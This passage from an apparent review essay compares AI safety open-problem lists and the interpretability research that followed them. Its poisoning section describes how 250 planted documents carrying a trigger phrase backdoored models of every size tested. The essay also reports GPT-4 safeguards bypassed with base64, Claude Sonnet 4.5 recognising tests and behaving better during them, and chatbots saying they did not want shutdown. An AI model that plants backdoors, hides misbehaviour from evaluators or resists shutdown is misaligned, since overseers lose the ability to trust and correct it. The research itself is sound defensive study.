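Another neglected problem is how to remove harmful capabilities that nobody knows a model has. Safety training can only suppress behaviour that developers have noticed. GPT-4 had learned to read text encoded in base64, and researchers used this to get round its safety training. GPT-4 Turbo, which Anwar and colleagues describe as a compressed version of the same model, was considerably worse at reading ciphers. Compression may therefore remove obscure abilities. Question 84 is whether compression is an effective way to do this, and what kinds of ability a model loses.

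The third is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. Krueger and Anwar considered it as alarming as jailbreaking but far less studied.

The paper does little to correct the imbalance, because its list has more questions on crowded topics than on neglected ones. Of the numbered questions, 17 are about interpretability and 11 are about jailbreaks and prompt injection, compared with six about data poisoning and one each about improving training-data attribution and removing unknown capabilities. Anwar and colleagues do call data poisoning "critically underresearched", and their interpretability chapter is quite critical of existing methods, which might put some students off the topic.

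### Are larger models easier to poison?

Data poisoning, the subject of a large study published in October 2025, shows how a question on the list can lead to a result. Developers train their models on more web text than they can check by hand, and almost anyone can publish on the web. An attacker could use this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests will probably miss it, since the model behaves normally the rest of the time.

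Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that an attacker could poison the training data of large image models for $60. At the time, nobody had shown the same for language model pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from web text. They thought the cost of pretraining was a key reason, and estimated that it had been about $300,000 for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters.

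The existing evidence on model size was mixed and came from later stages of training. Alexander Wan and colleagues had found that larger models were more vulnerable to backdoors affecting one task, but less vulnerable to general-purpose ones. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr had found no substantial difference between models of 7 and 13 billion parameters when they poisoned the human feedback used in RLHF. Question 128 therefore asks how scale affects vulnerability at each stage of training, and whether the effect differs between narrow and general backdoors.

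Anwar and colleagues also suggested a cheaper way to begin, which is to take a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public and continue training it with some poisoned text added. They proposed measuring what percentage of the data an attacker would have to poison, and whether it matters if the poisoned text comes early or late in training.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage was the wrong thing to measure. Their reasoning starts from the fact that larger models need more training data. A common rule for using computing power efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter. If an attacker plants n documents with an average length of 1,680 tokens, their share of the training data is

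share = 1,680n / 20N

where N is the number of parameters. For 250 documents, this is 0.0035% of the data for a model with 600 million parameters, but only 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Suppose that 250 documents are enough to attack the smaller model. If success depended on the share, an attacker would need about 5,400 documents for the larger one. If it depended on the number, 250 would still be enough.

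To find out, Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of clean data. They ran each of the 24 set-ups three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This backdoor is fairly harmless, but the researchers could test for it during pretraining, whereas most others can only be measured after further training. They measured perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50.

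The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The word "near-constant" in the title is accurate because the results for 250 documents varied. In Anthropic's published charts, the smallest model finished with an increase of about 240, while the two largest reached between 400 and 500. With 500 documents, all four sizes finished close together.

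Souly and colleagues then used the approach that needs less compute and continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Introducing the poison a quarter of the way through the original training, halfway through or almost at the end made little difference. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

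The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most.

This answers part of question 128. For simple backdoors planted during pretraining, a large model is no harder to attack than a small one. In practice it may be easier, because a larger dataset gives an attacker more places to plant the same number of documents. But Souly and colleagues did not test RLHF, and their fine-tuning experiments varied the amount of data, not the size of the model. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards. Anthropic cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger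 models or for more harmful behaviour, such as ignoring safety training.

It is also uncertain whether such a backdoor would survive until the public used the model. In a limited test, the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining did not survive later training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found that backdoors could persist, especially in larger models, but they planted theirs after pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues studied a different kind of poisoning, meant to make a model favour one company over another. They found that larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), which concerns damage to a model's general performance, reports that sensitivity to poisoning depends on both scale and how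 far training has progressed.

Whether larger models are more vulnerable depends on the kind of attack and when someone tests the model. This question was a good choice for a dissertation because it was specific enough to test and its first clear answer led to several more questions.

### Who answered the question

The people who answered it were mostly not newcomers. Rando, who designed and ran the main pretraining experiments in the 2025 study, had been a major contributor to the agenda. Nicholas Carlini and Robert Kirk, senior advisers on the study, had discussed the idea and early outlines of the agenda with Anwar and colleagues. Carlini had also co-written the 2021 list. Xander Davies, another core contributor to the study, was the second author of the 2023 paper on RLHF.

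There is no sign that the agenda prompted the study either. Souly and colleagues do not cite it. They took the gibberish attack from a 2024 paper by Rando, Carlini, Tramèr and others, and Tramèr had been an adviser on the agenda. A missing citation does not rule out influence, and Rando obviously knew the agenda. But he had published on poisoning before it appeared, and the agenda cites that work, so in his case it described research he was already pursuing.

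The six authors based only at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, are the most likely to be newcomers. None of them helped write the agenda. Ed Chapman, one of the six, ran the early experiments with Davies that led to the study's central hypothesis. The paper does not record what drew him to the subject or whether he had worked on safety before.

Universities also took part. Davies and Gal (2025) presented the study as joint work by their Oxford research group, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Turing Institute. But Davies and Yarin Gal also worked at the Security Institute, so they don't count here as outside academics.

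An outsider would have struggled to pay for the main experiment. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The agenda estimated $300,000 for the smallest version of Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion tokens. At that rate, training a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens would cost about $70,000. Souly and colleagues trained nine such models, which would cost about $650,000, and another 63 models besides. The Pythia experiments were much cheaper, and the researchers ran them on publicly funded British computers. An academic newcomer could have run those experiments, which are close to what the agenda had recommended as a first step.

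### Choosing among 214 questions

Because the list is so long, newcomers from many fields can find a problem that suits them. A statistician could work on training-data attribution, a security researcher on backdoors, and a lawyer on who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. The 2016 and 2023 papers suit a much narrower range of readers.

The disadvantage is that the agenda doesn't tell readers where to begin. Both the paper and the website list the questions by topic, without ranking them by importance, difficulty or cost. The 2023 paper at least labelled its problems as tractable or fundamental, even if some of the labels were doubtful. Anwar and colleagues encourage readers to choose the sections that best match their interests.

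The questions also vary widely in size, although each was meant to be about the size of a dissertation. Question 89 is about how well certain precautions keep test questions out of a model's training data. A student could compare those precautions experimentally and finish within a year or two. Question 183 is whether governments should try to moderate the pace of AI progress, which political theorists and economists could argue about for decades.

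There are good reasons not to rank the questions. The subjects differ so much that any order would have been hard to justify, and a short list of top priorities might have drawn researchers into a new cluster, which Krueger and Anwar wanted to avoid. The best question for a particular person also depends on their skills, equipment and potential collaborators.

The agenda leaves readers to choose by interest, which may not spread them across the questions, because students tend to be interested in topics they have already heard of, and those are likely to be crowded. First-year students are also the readers least able to tell a promising question from a hopeless one. An experienced professor changing subject could recognise a problem that suits their methods. The agenda may therefore work better for established outside academics than for the beginners it was meant for, unless the beginner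 has a supervisor who can help with the choice.

The authors could have given more guidance without ranking every question. In each chapter, they could have marked one or two questions that a student could start on with a small budget, as they did in effect when they suggested using public models to study poisoning. The forum post by Krueger and Anwar is more helpful than the paper in this respect, because in it they say which problems they consider neglected and likely to matter. However, they published it on a website for people already interested in alignment, where an academic from another field is unlikely to find it.

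## The 2025 review of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability was one of the topics that Krueger and Anwar considered crowded in 2024. The next large open-problem paper, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), covered only this field. It reviewed the field's methods and described what researchers still could not do with them. The 29 authors worked at AI companies, universities and non-profit groups. They included Stephen Casper, first author of the 2023 paper on RLHF, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had published a very different list of problems two years earlier.

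Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Lee Sharkey then worked, combined the authors' views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The funder paid for the work, gave feedback at several stages and issued its own call for research proposals in 2026. According to a note under the abstract, the paper does not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author, so readers can't assume that all 29 authors would recommend a given problem. A list prepared for a funder may also be more useful for identifying where a field needs effort than for helping a student decide where to begin.

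Developers design the training process, but nobody writes the procedure that the trained network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that procedure. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for success, under which researchers understand a network's mechanisms only if they can use that knowledge to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

In a well-known example, Nanda and several co-authors trained a small network to add numbers on a dial with 113 positions, where 100 + 20 = 7. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network instead turned each number into a rotation around a circle, combined the two rotations and read off the answer. Both methods give the same answers, so the researchers had to look inside the network to find out which one it used.

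### Splitting a network into parts

Sharkey and colleagues describe this kind of reverse engineering as three steps. Researchers split the network into parts, hypothesize what each part does, and then test the hypothesis. If it fails, they have to improve either the hypothesis or the way they split the network.

Neurons, the network's smallest units, are an obvious but poor choice of parts because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Attention heads, which move information between words, have the same problem, and whole layers are too coarse.

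A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a network with only two dimensions could represent three features whose directions point 120 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far its current state points in that feature's direction. If one feature is active with strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. Treating negative readings as zero gives the right answer. If two features are active with strength 1, both read only 0.5. If all three are, they cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

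Sparse dictionary learning is a family of methods for recovering these overlapping directions. The best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. For a list of activations x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f shows how active one "latent" is, and each column of D is the direction that belongs to that latent. There are usually far more latents than entries in x. In a standard version, training chooses W, b, D and c to minimise

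‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second penalises active latents. Researchers hope that each latent will then correspond to one feature that the model uses.

Sharkey and colleagues list eight limitations of this approach. The easiest to measure is reconstruction error. Researchers replace a model's activations x with the reconstruction x̂ and check how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. When they did this to GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million latents, it performed like a model trained with 10% of the computing power. A larger dictionary reduces the error but takes more computing power. In the extreme case, it would have one latent for every data point, which would explain nothing.

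The dictionary may also lack the concept someone needs. Autoencoders trained on web text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat conversations did. This casts doubt on researchers' hope that the method would find a network's basic units, which should not depend so much on the text used to look for them.

The most basic limitation is that a dictionary describes activations but not the parameters that produce them. It may show that a feature is active without showing how the network computed it. The open problem at this step is therefore how to split a network into parts, and researchers still lack a satisfactory definition of a feature.

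### Describing the parts and testing the descriptions

To describe a part, researchers often collect the texts that activate it most and look for a common pattern. This is easy to do badly. In a study of BERT, an early language model, people gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. Researchers also find plausible patterns for directions they choose arbitrarily.

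Interventions give better evidence of what a part does. In activation patching, researchers run a model on "the capital of France is", insert some of its activations from "the capital of Italy is" and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, those activations carry information about the difference between the prompts. The test would miss the parts that make the model name a city, because the model uses them for both prompts. Large models have too many parts to patch one by one, and the faster methods are approximations. The open problem here is to develop attribution methods that are efficient and accurate.

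The review criticizes the field most for how it tests explanations, saying that researchers have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions. Better practice would be to predict what happens when someone deletes part of the network, or to replace that part with a hand-built substitute and check that the network still works. The hardest test is whether an explanation helps someone do a practical task better than simpler methods would, and few researchers had made that comparison fairly. The field also lacked agreed benchmarks and a standard network that everyone could study, as biologists study the fruit fly.

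Researchers can also start with a concept and search for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. Probes take little compute, but they find only concepts that someone thought to look for, and they may pick up information that the network never uses.

### From methods to goals

All of this belongs to the first of the review's three groups of problems, which covers methods and foundations. The second group covers applications, and for each goal Sharkey and colleagues discuss how well researchers would need to split a network into parts and describe them.

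| Goal | What researchers would need | Progress or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and auditing | Rough descriptions may be enough | A warning sign may not distinguish recognising deception from engaging in it |
| Editing and control | A way to isolate one piece of knowledge from the rest | Later work exposed flaws in ROME, an early method for editing facts |
| Predicting behaviour | For strong guarantees, a description of the whole network | Proofs of accuracy exist for a one-layer network on an artificial task |
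| Better training and faster models | Knowledge of which computations matter | Some models can skip steps without changing their output |
| Scientific discovery | Deeper descriptions and expertise in the subject | Chess grandmasters learned new concepts from the program AlphaZero |

Organising the problems this way is useful because it shows that progress on one method will not help every goal equally. Someone who wants to monitor models could start with today's imperfect tools, but editing models depends much more on better ways of splitting a network into parts. Sharkey and colleagues think monitoring and auditing are particularly promising, since most of machine learning already works on controlling behaviour and hardly anyone else studies the mechanisms behind it.

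The third group covers sociotechnical questions, such as how interpretability could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act or help investigators explain an incident. It also covers exaggerated claims, such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 statement to a British parliamentary inquiry that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues call that statement false. This part would interest a lawyer or a philosopher of science, but it doesn't list numbered questions on governance as the 2024 agenda does.

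### Sorting four numbers

Nanda's earlier list, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, was much more practical than the 2025 review. It appeared in 2022 and 2023 as a series of forum posts, with an introduction, nine posts on different topics and a guide to getting started. It falls somewhere between an open-problem paper and a set of starter exercises.

Problem 3.1 in *Interpreting Algorithmic Problems*, which is marked for beginners, is to work out how a network sorts lists of a fixed length. The entry is a single line with an example of the data: a start marker, the numbers 4 6 2 9, a middle marker and 2 4 6 9. It contrasts clearly with the problem of reconstruction error in the 2025 review.

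| | Sorting a list (Nanda) | Reconstruction error (Sharkey and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One small network and one task | A weakness of a whole family of methods, which may need replacing |
| Difficulty label | Beginner | None |
| Tools supplied | A data format, a starter guide, a code library and small trained models | A summary of earlier results, with references |
| First week | Train the network and test a first hypothesis | Read the main papers and measure the error of a published autoencoder |
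| Sign of success | An explanation that predicts when the network will be right or wrong | No agreed level of acceptable error |

A student could start on the sorting problem within a day, because a short program can generate as many training lists as necessary, with the correct answers. Once the network sorts new lists reliably, the student might guess that it always picks the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. If the guess is right, the network should leave out the second 4 when given the list 4 6 4 9. The student can check this and then use activation patching to see whether changing one number inside the network has the expected effect.

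A researcher can know the right answer to a task without knowing how the network gets it. The review cites cases where different teams explained the same behaviour in different ways. One involves a 2023 paper on how small networks learn certain mathematical operations, co-written by Bilal Chughtai, the review's second author. A beginner's explanation could therefore pass several tests and still be wrong.

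The first week on reconstruction error would also be worthwhile. A student could put a published autoencoder into GPT-2, a small and fairly old model, and reproduce the drop in performance. But to solve the open problem, they would have to improve on methods that well-funded company teams have worked on for years.

Readers of Nanda's list soon made it easier to use. One built a table, announced in *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability*, so that people could sort the problems by difficulty, avoid duplicating work and find collaborators. A later browsable version, which shares the 2025 review's title, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has separate columns for finished work, work in progress and requests for help. When someone on a forum asked *In your preferred area of AI alignment, what is the simplest concrete unsolved problem?*, a commenter recommended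 Nanda's series.

These columns could be better evidence of recruitment than citations, because they can link a person to a particular problem on the list. But anyone who found the table was probably already reading alignment forums. Some of the problems are also out of date, as Apollo Research has remarked, although an exercise like sorting a list is still good practice.

### What moved after January 2025

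Sharkey and colleagues released the first version of the review in January 2025, and the machine learning journal TMLR published a revised version in September. By then, researchers, including several of the review's authors, had made progress on two of the eight limitations of sparse dictionary learning.

In one advance, Dan Braun and four colleagues responded to the complaint that dictionaries describe activations and ignore parameters by proposing a way to split up the parameters directly. Three of the five (Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Stefan Heimersheim) also co-wrote the review. Their method appeared in the same month as the review's first version, so the review can't have prompted it. The review's September version added a call for researchers to explore "very different approaches" of this kind.

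The other advance concerned features spread across several layers, which are hard to turn into a causal explanation. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed circuit tracing, a method that maps how features combine to produce an output. In their revised version, Sharkey and colleagues credited it with progress on this problem. Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey co-wrote both the review and the circuit tracing paper, and Chris Olah, joint lead author of the 2016 list, also worked on circuit tracing. The conclusion is slightly less hopeful in the September revision, which adds "if they can be achieved" to the January version's mention of achieving the field's ambitious goals.

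There was also progress on the problem of missing concepts, but mostly because the evidence against sparse autoencoders grew. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on them. In 2025 Lewis Smith and seven colleagues, including Nanda and his fellow review author Arthur Conmy, published negative results and announced that the team would give this research lower priority. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few understandable latents would perform better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it largely did not. Attempts to use autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model also went poorly.

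Other researchers doubted whether readable latents showed anything about what a model had learned. Thomas Heap and three colleagues reported in January 2025 that sparse autoencoders can "interpret" networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The debate has continued in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on whether the method beats random baselines, and in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey. Researchers now have more shared tests, such as the benchmark SAEBench and the controlled testbed in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), but they also disagree about the tests, as the title *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) suggests.

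The review holds up fairly well against these results. It warned that useful concepts might be missing and that researchers too rarely compared their tools with simpler ones. A student would have been better prepared by paying attention to the section on testing than by reading the review as a recommendation to build better autoencoders, since one of the leading teams was about to scale back that work.

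### The turn towards practical goals

In late 2025 the DeepMind team explained a broader change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda also presented in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The team no longer has complete reverse engineering as its main aim. It starts with a practical safety goal and chooses a "proxy task", a measurable problem on current models that would show progress towards that goal. It tries the simplest methods first.

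The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The misalignment rate had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well during them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to identify a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted this direction as the model ran, the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders had not provided a better direction, despite years of work on them.

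This is good evidence that a partial understanding of a model can be useful, but weaker evidence against more ambitious research, since one success with a simple method does not show what a fuller understanding would make possible. Google DeepMind does not claim that such research should stop, and its team still finds autoencoders helpful for discovering things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. Nanda was blunter with Wiblin, telling him that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead.

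One reader objected in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that important science often comes from open-ended curiosity, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. The disagreement is partly about time. The team allows for curiosity, but aims to explore for only about two weeks before looking for a task to test its ideas. It also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility of human-level AI within two to five. A professor who expects slower progress could reasonably accept the advice about testing and ignore the deadline.

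Another commenter, who co-wrote the 2021 list, wrote that he had deliberately left interpretability out because he was sceptical of it. He thought the disappointing results were entirely foreseeable. According to Wiblin, the field nevertheless grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

The newest broad statement of the field's problems is *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026). It asks whether understanding models makes them safer, and concludes that researchers have largely assumed so without testing it. It identifies evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems. Only two of its 27 authors, Stella Biderman and Mor Geva, had also worked on the 2025 review, so the emphasis on testing has support well beyond the review's authors.

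One problem that Barez and colleagues raise goes beyond reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder could reproduce a model's activations very accurately and still work differently, since two networks can produce the same output by different methods. If researchers found no mechanism for deception in the simplified copy, they could not conclude that the original had none. Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether matching interventions have matching effects in both networks, and looking for a mathematical limit on how much the two can differ internally when their outputs are close.

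"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" also discusses newer model designs. Many current models contain groups of small networks called experts, sometimes 256 or more, and use only a few for each input. Activation patching can change which experts the model uses later, so researchers can't easily tell whether an effect came from the activation they changed or from the change of experts. A student who has practised only on small networks without experts will not have met this difficulty.

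### A list for students and a list for professors

Nanda's format suits most students better. The difficulty labels help them avoid hopeless problems, the tools save them weeks of programming, and a small network gives them results quickly enough to learn from mistakes. Chughtai started with small problems, studying simple mathematical tasks, and went on to help lead the 2025 review. But Nanda co-authored that early work, so Chughtai's career is better evidence that small problems are valuable with a good mentor than that lists recruit newcomers.

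The review is more useful to established academics, who can spend years on a problem and already have methods of their own. A mathematician could start from its discussion of theories that might explain why networks generalise. One of these is singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics studied by Daniel Murfet, a co-author then at the University of Melbourne. A biologist might prefer the section on scientific discovery. Sharkey and colleagues write that few scientists can do this work because it requires knowledge of machine learning, interpretability and the scientific subject. The biologist would bring the subject knowledge, which interpretability researchers usually lack. But Murfet was in the field before the review appeared, so his example shows only that mathematical expertise suits the field.

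A supervisor could combine the two formats by turning a broad problem from the review into a proxy task. In one experiment that the DeepMind team recommends as an example to follow, researchers trained a hidden goal into a language model and challenged colleagues to find it. A student could use the same design to compare sparse autoencoders with questioning the model directly. The project would be small enough for a beginner and have a known answer to check against, and either result would help show whether the more complicated tool is worth using. Barez and colleagues also provide code notebooks that reproduce key findings, so a student in 2026 has more to start from than the original review alone.

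## How the framing changed between 2016 and 2026, and what readers prefer

Who takes up a list of open problems depends on how the paper frames them, as well as on their size and difficulty. Framing includes the harm the paper describes, the readers it is written for and the reason it gives for working on the problems. A statistician who would never open a paper about superintelligent machines might read one about chatbots that leak private data, even if the technical problems were much the same.

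The 2016 list and the 2025 review differ in almost every part of their framing, but the change between them was uneven.

| | 2016 list | 2021 list | 2023 paper on RLHF | 2024 agenda | 2025 interpretability review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | "Accidents" caused by poor design (section 1) | "Long-term and long-tail risks" (section 1) | Flaws in chatbots already on sale (section 1) | Harms from "current and forthcoming" models (section 1.1) | No single harm; the difficulty is not knowing how networks work (part on methods) |
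| Systems discussed | Learning agents, pictured as a "fictional robot" (section 2) | Large models in "high-stakes settings" (abstract) | Language models such as GPT-4 and Claude (section 1) | Language models, including agents and groups of agents (sections 2.5 and 2.6) | Neural networks of many kinds, including AlphaZero (part on applications) |
| Reader addressed | "AI and machine learning communities" (section 1) | "Technical ML researchers" (section 5) | "Industry practitioners" and researchers (section 1) | "Junior researchers" and newcomers (reader's guide) | Probably specialists and funders, given who paid for it |
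| Size of a typical problem | A research topic, with "potential experiments" (section 7) | A direction to start "in the next few years" (section 1) | Anything from a fixable flaw to a limit of the method (section 3) | "A graduate thesis" (section 1.1) | Often years of work (part on methods) |
| Existential risk | Set aside as "extreme scenarios" (section 1) | In an appendix, as "permanent catastrophes" (A.3) | In the background, with "superhuman models" (section 3.1.2) | Mostly left to others: "we do not cover speculative challenges" (section 5.1) | Not one of the main goals, though deception comes up under monitoring (part on applications) |
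| Policy | One line among neighbouring topics (section 8) | "Integral to safe deployment", but left to others (section 5) | A section on governance and disclosure (section 5) | A chapter with 34 questions (section 4.5) | Part of the group of sociotechnical problems |

### From an imaginary robot to real chatbots

Amodei and colleagues used their cleaning robot to make abstract problems easy to picture. They were most concerned about systems that act directly on the world, such as those that control industrial processes. They wrote that systems that only make recommendations to people usually have "relatively limited potential to cause harm".

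In 2023, Casper and colleagues opened their paper with the failings of systems that mostly produced text. Some chatbots had favoured particular political views or said that they did not want to be shut down. Such examples made the subject much easier to introduce, because readers could open a chatbot and watch it make something up. Readers in 2016 had to accept that a robot might one day put a wet mop in a socket.

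The 2016 list drew partly on experience, however. Some of its authors had trained speech recognisers that gave wrong answers with high confidence. By 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Hendrycks and colleagues were citing real disasters. One was the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. They also cited the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, as evidence that competition can push companies and their inspectors to take shortcuts.

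Agents later became a research topic again, this time as software. Anwar and colleagues devoted one chapter of the 2024 agenda to language models that act on a user's behalf and another to groups of them. They warned that vague instructions could lead such agents to cause side effects, and that pursuing a goal could lead to reward hacking, deception and attempts to gain power. Side effects and reward hacking were both on the 2016 list. Now that agents work for hours on real computers, the parts of that list that seemed least relevant to chatbots are practical concerns again.

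### From fixing a problem to finding the limits of a method

The 2016 list typically describes a problem, suggests a remedy, points out the remedy's flaws and invites the reader to improve it. For example, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for its "empowerment", a measure of how much information its actions can carry into its future surroundings, to keep it out of positions where it could easily do damage. But a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes gives an agent only two choices, so it adds at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a switch for a desk lamp. The penalty could also lead a robot to break a vase now to remove its own option of breaking it later. Amodei and colleagues still thought a better version of the measure was worth looking for.

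Casper and colleagues also list remedies, but they mainly argue that no version of RLHF will be enough. They quote Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, calling the method a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems. In their view, relying on it alone risks "doubling-down on flawed approaches", so developers need several layers of protection.

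Part of this shift reflects progress. The limits of RLHF for chatbots could not have been listed in 2016, because nobody had yet trained a chatbot with it. The call for several layers of protection was not new, since Hendrycks and colleagues had already compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice might cover. The 2023 paper also labels more than half of its problems tractable, meaning that researchers could still fix them.

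A paper about limits probably attracts somewhat different readers than one about remedies. Engineers may prefer to improve a remedy, while theorists may prefer to prove that a limit exists, as Lang and colleagues did for evaluators who see only part of a situation.

### From engineering to governance and values

The 2016 list has one line on policy, about how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences of machine learning. Hendrycks and colleagues went further in 2021, arguing that companies do not pursue only the public interest and that an economy that maximises wealth will not serve every human value. They still proposed something to build, a system trained to do well in a philosophy olympiad, as a step towards one that could find mistakes in people's stated goals.

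By 2023, discussion of values had turned to the particular people who evaluate model outputs. Casper and colleagues reported that roughly half of the evaluators in one OpenAI project were from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. Such a group's preferences could shape a product used worldwide. They also noted that OpenAI had paid workers in Kenya less than $2 an hour for emotionally demanding work. On regulation, they pointed to the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of clinical trials but left detailed policy proposals to others.

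The 2024 agenda gives governance the most space. Anwar and colleagues count a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harms, which depends on how people use it as well as how it works. They point out that aligning a system could make it more dangerous if its developer had bad intentions. Their governance questions include who owns the text a model writes (question 211) and how corporate power influences academic research (question 190).

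This goes some way towards the sociotechnical framing that Raji and Dobbe had asked for. Question 187 is about how to give the groups most affected by language models a say in governance, although posing the question does not itself involve them. Anwar and colleagues also admit that their sociotechnical chapters favour the aspects that research could address. The 2025 review returned to a mainly technical framing, as expected for a paper on a technical field. With only five papers of such different scope, it is hard to separate a trend in framing from the choice of subject.

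### Lists for governments and risk managers

Some of the governance questions in the 2024 agenda are engineering problems. Question 210 is how to verify that a developer trained a model only on the data it declared. Question 213 is whether limits on computing power would still work if developers could spread training across many separate machines. In July 2024, Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and colleagues published a paper on such problems, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. A cryptographer or chip designer could work on them without having an opinion about superintelligence.

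In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. They included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, members of several governments' AI safety institutes, and academics from China, the United States and elsewhere. The meeting produced an official list, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025). A planning committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song prepared the first draft from existing reports and agendas, including the 2024 agenda by Anwar and colleagues.

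The document covers three areas of technical research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after their release. It is meant to help scientists talk to policymakers, but it leaves out research on policy. It argues that rival companies and countries can share some safety research without much harm to their own interests, as Boeing and Airbus do when they cooperate on aviation safety. This argument gives governments a good reason to fund research, but it would hardly help a student choose a thesis topic.

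*The Singapore Consensus* also has a separate heading for the risk of losing control of AI systems, alongside audits and benchmarks. Amodei and colleagues had set extreme scenarios aside nine years earlier, but this document, which company and government staff helped write, treated one such scenario as an ordinary research topic.

The organisers updated the document after a second meeting in May 2026. They made societal resilience a fourth area because misuse and malfunctions had increased despite preventive measures. This area includes research on repairing vulnerable software quickly and on reporting incidents. The update also says that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For AI-generated sexual images of children, it describes the science as comparatively mature and the main obstacles as standardisation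 and adoption. Recruiting more researchers would do little to solve a problem of that kind.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its list. It goes through the stages of risk management as international standards define them, from planning to mitigation, and classifies each problem by why it remains open. Experts may not agree on an answer, AI companies' practices may conflict with established risk management, or organisations may have failed to apply an answer that experts already accept. It also identifies who is best placed to deal with each problem, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies, researchers or outside evaluators.

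Two gaps they discuss show why this is useful. Methods for anticipating how people might misuse a general-purpose model are still immature, which looks like a lack of scientific agreement. Developers also publish model cards (documents that describe what a model is for and where it falls short) inconsistently, although the idea dates from 2019. That looks like a failure to apply an accepted answer. A doctoral student could write a thesis on the first gap, while closing the second depends on managers who care about publishing the cards or regulators who require it.

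For newcomers, these labels may be more useful than the 2023 paper's distinction between tractable and fundamental problems, because they show whether a problem needs more research. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area may have few listed problems because it is too poorly understood for anyone to identify them yet. They use "problem" for challenges that people will have to keep managing as well as for those they can solve, which partly answers the objection in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety problems are not the sort of thing one solves. However, they wrote the paper mainly to help organisations coordinate their work, not to recruit beginners.

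### What machine learning researchers liked

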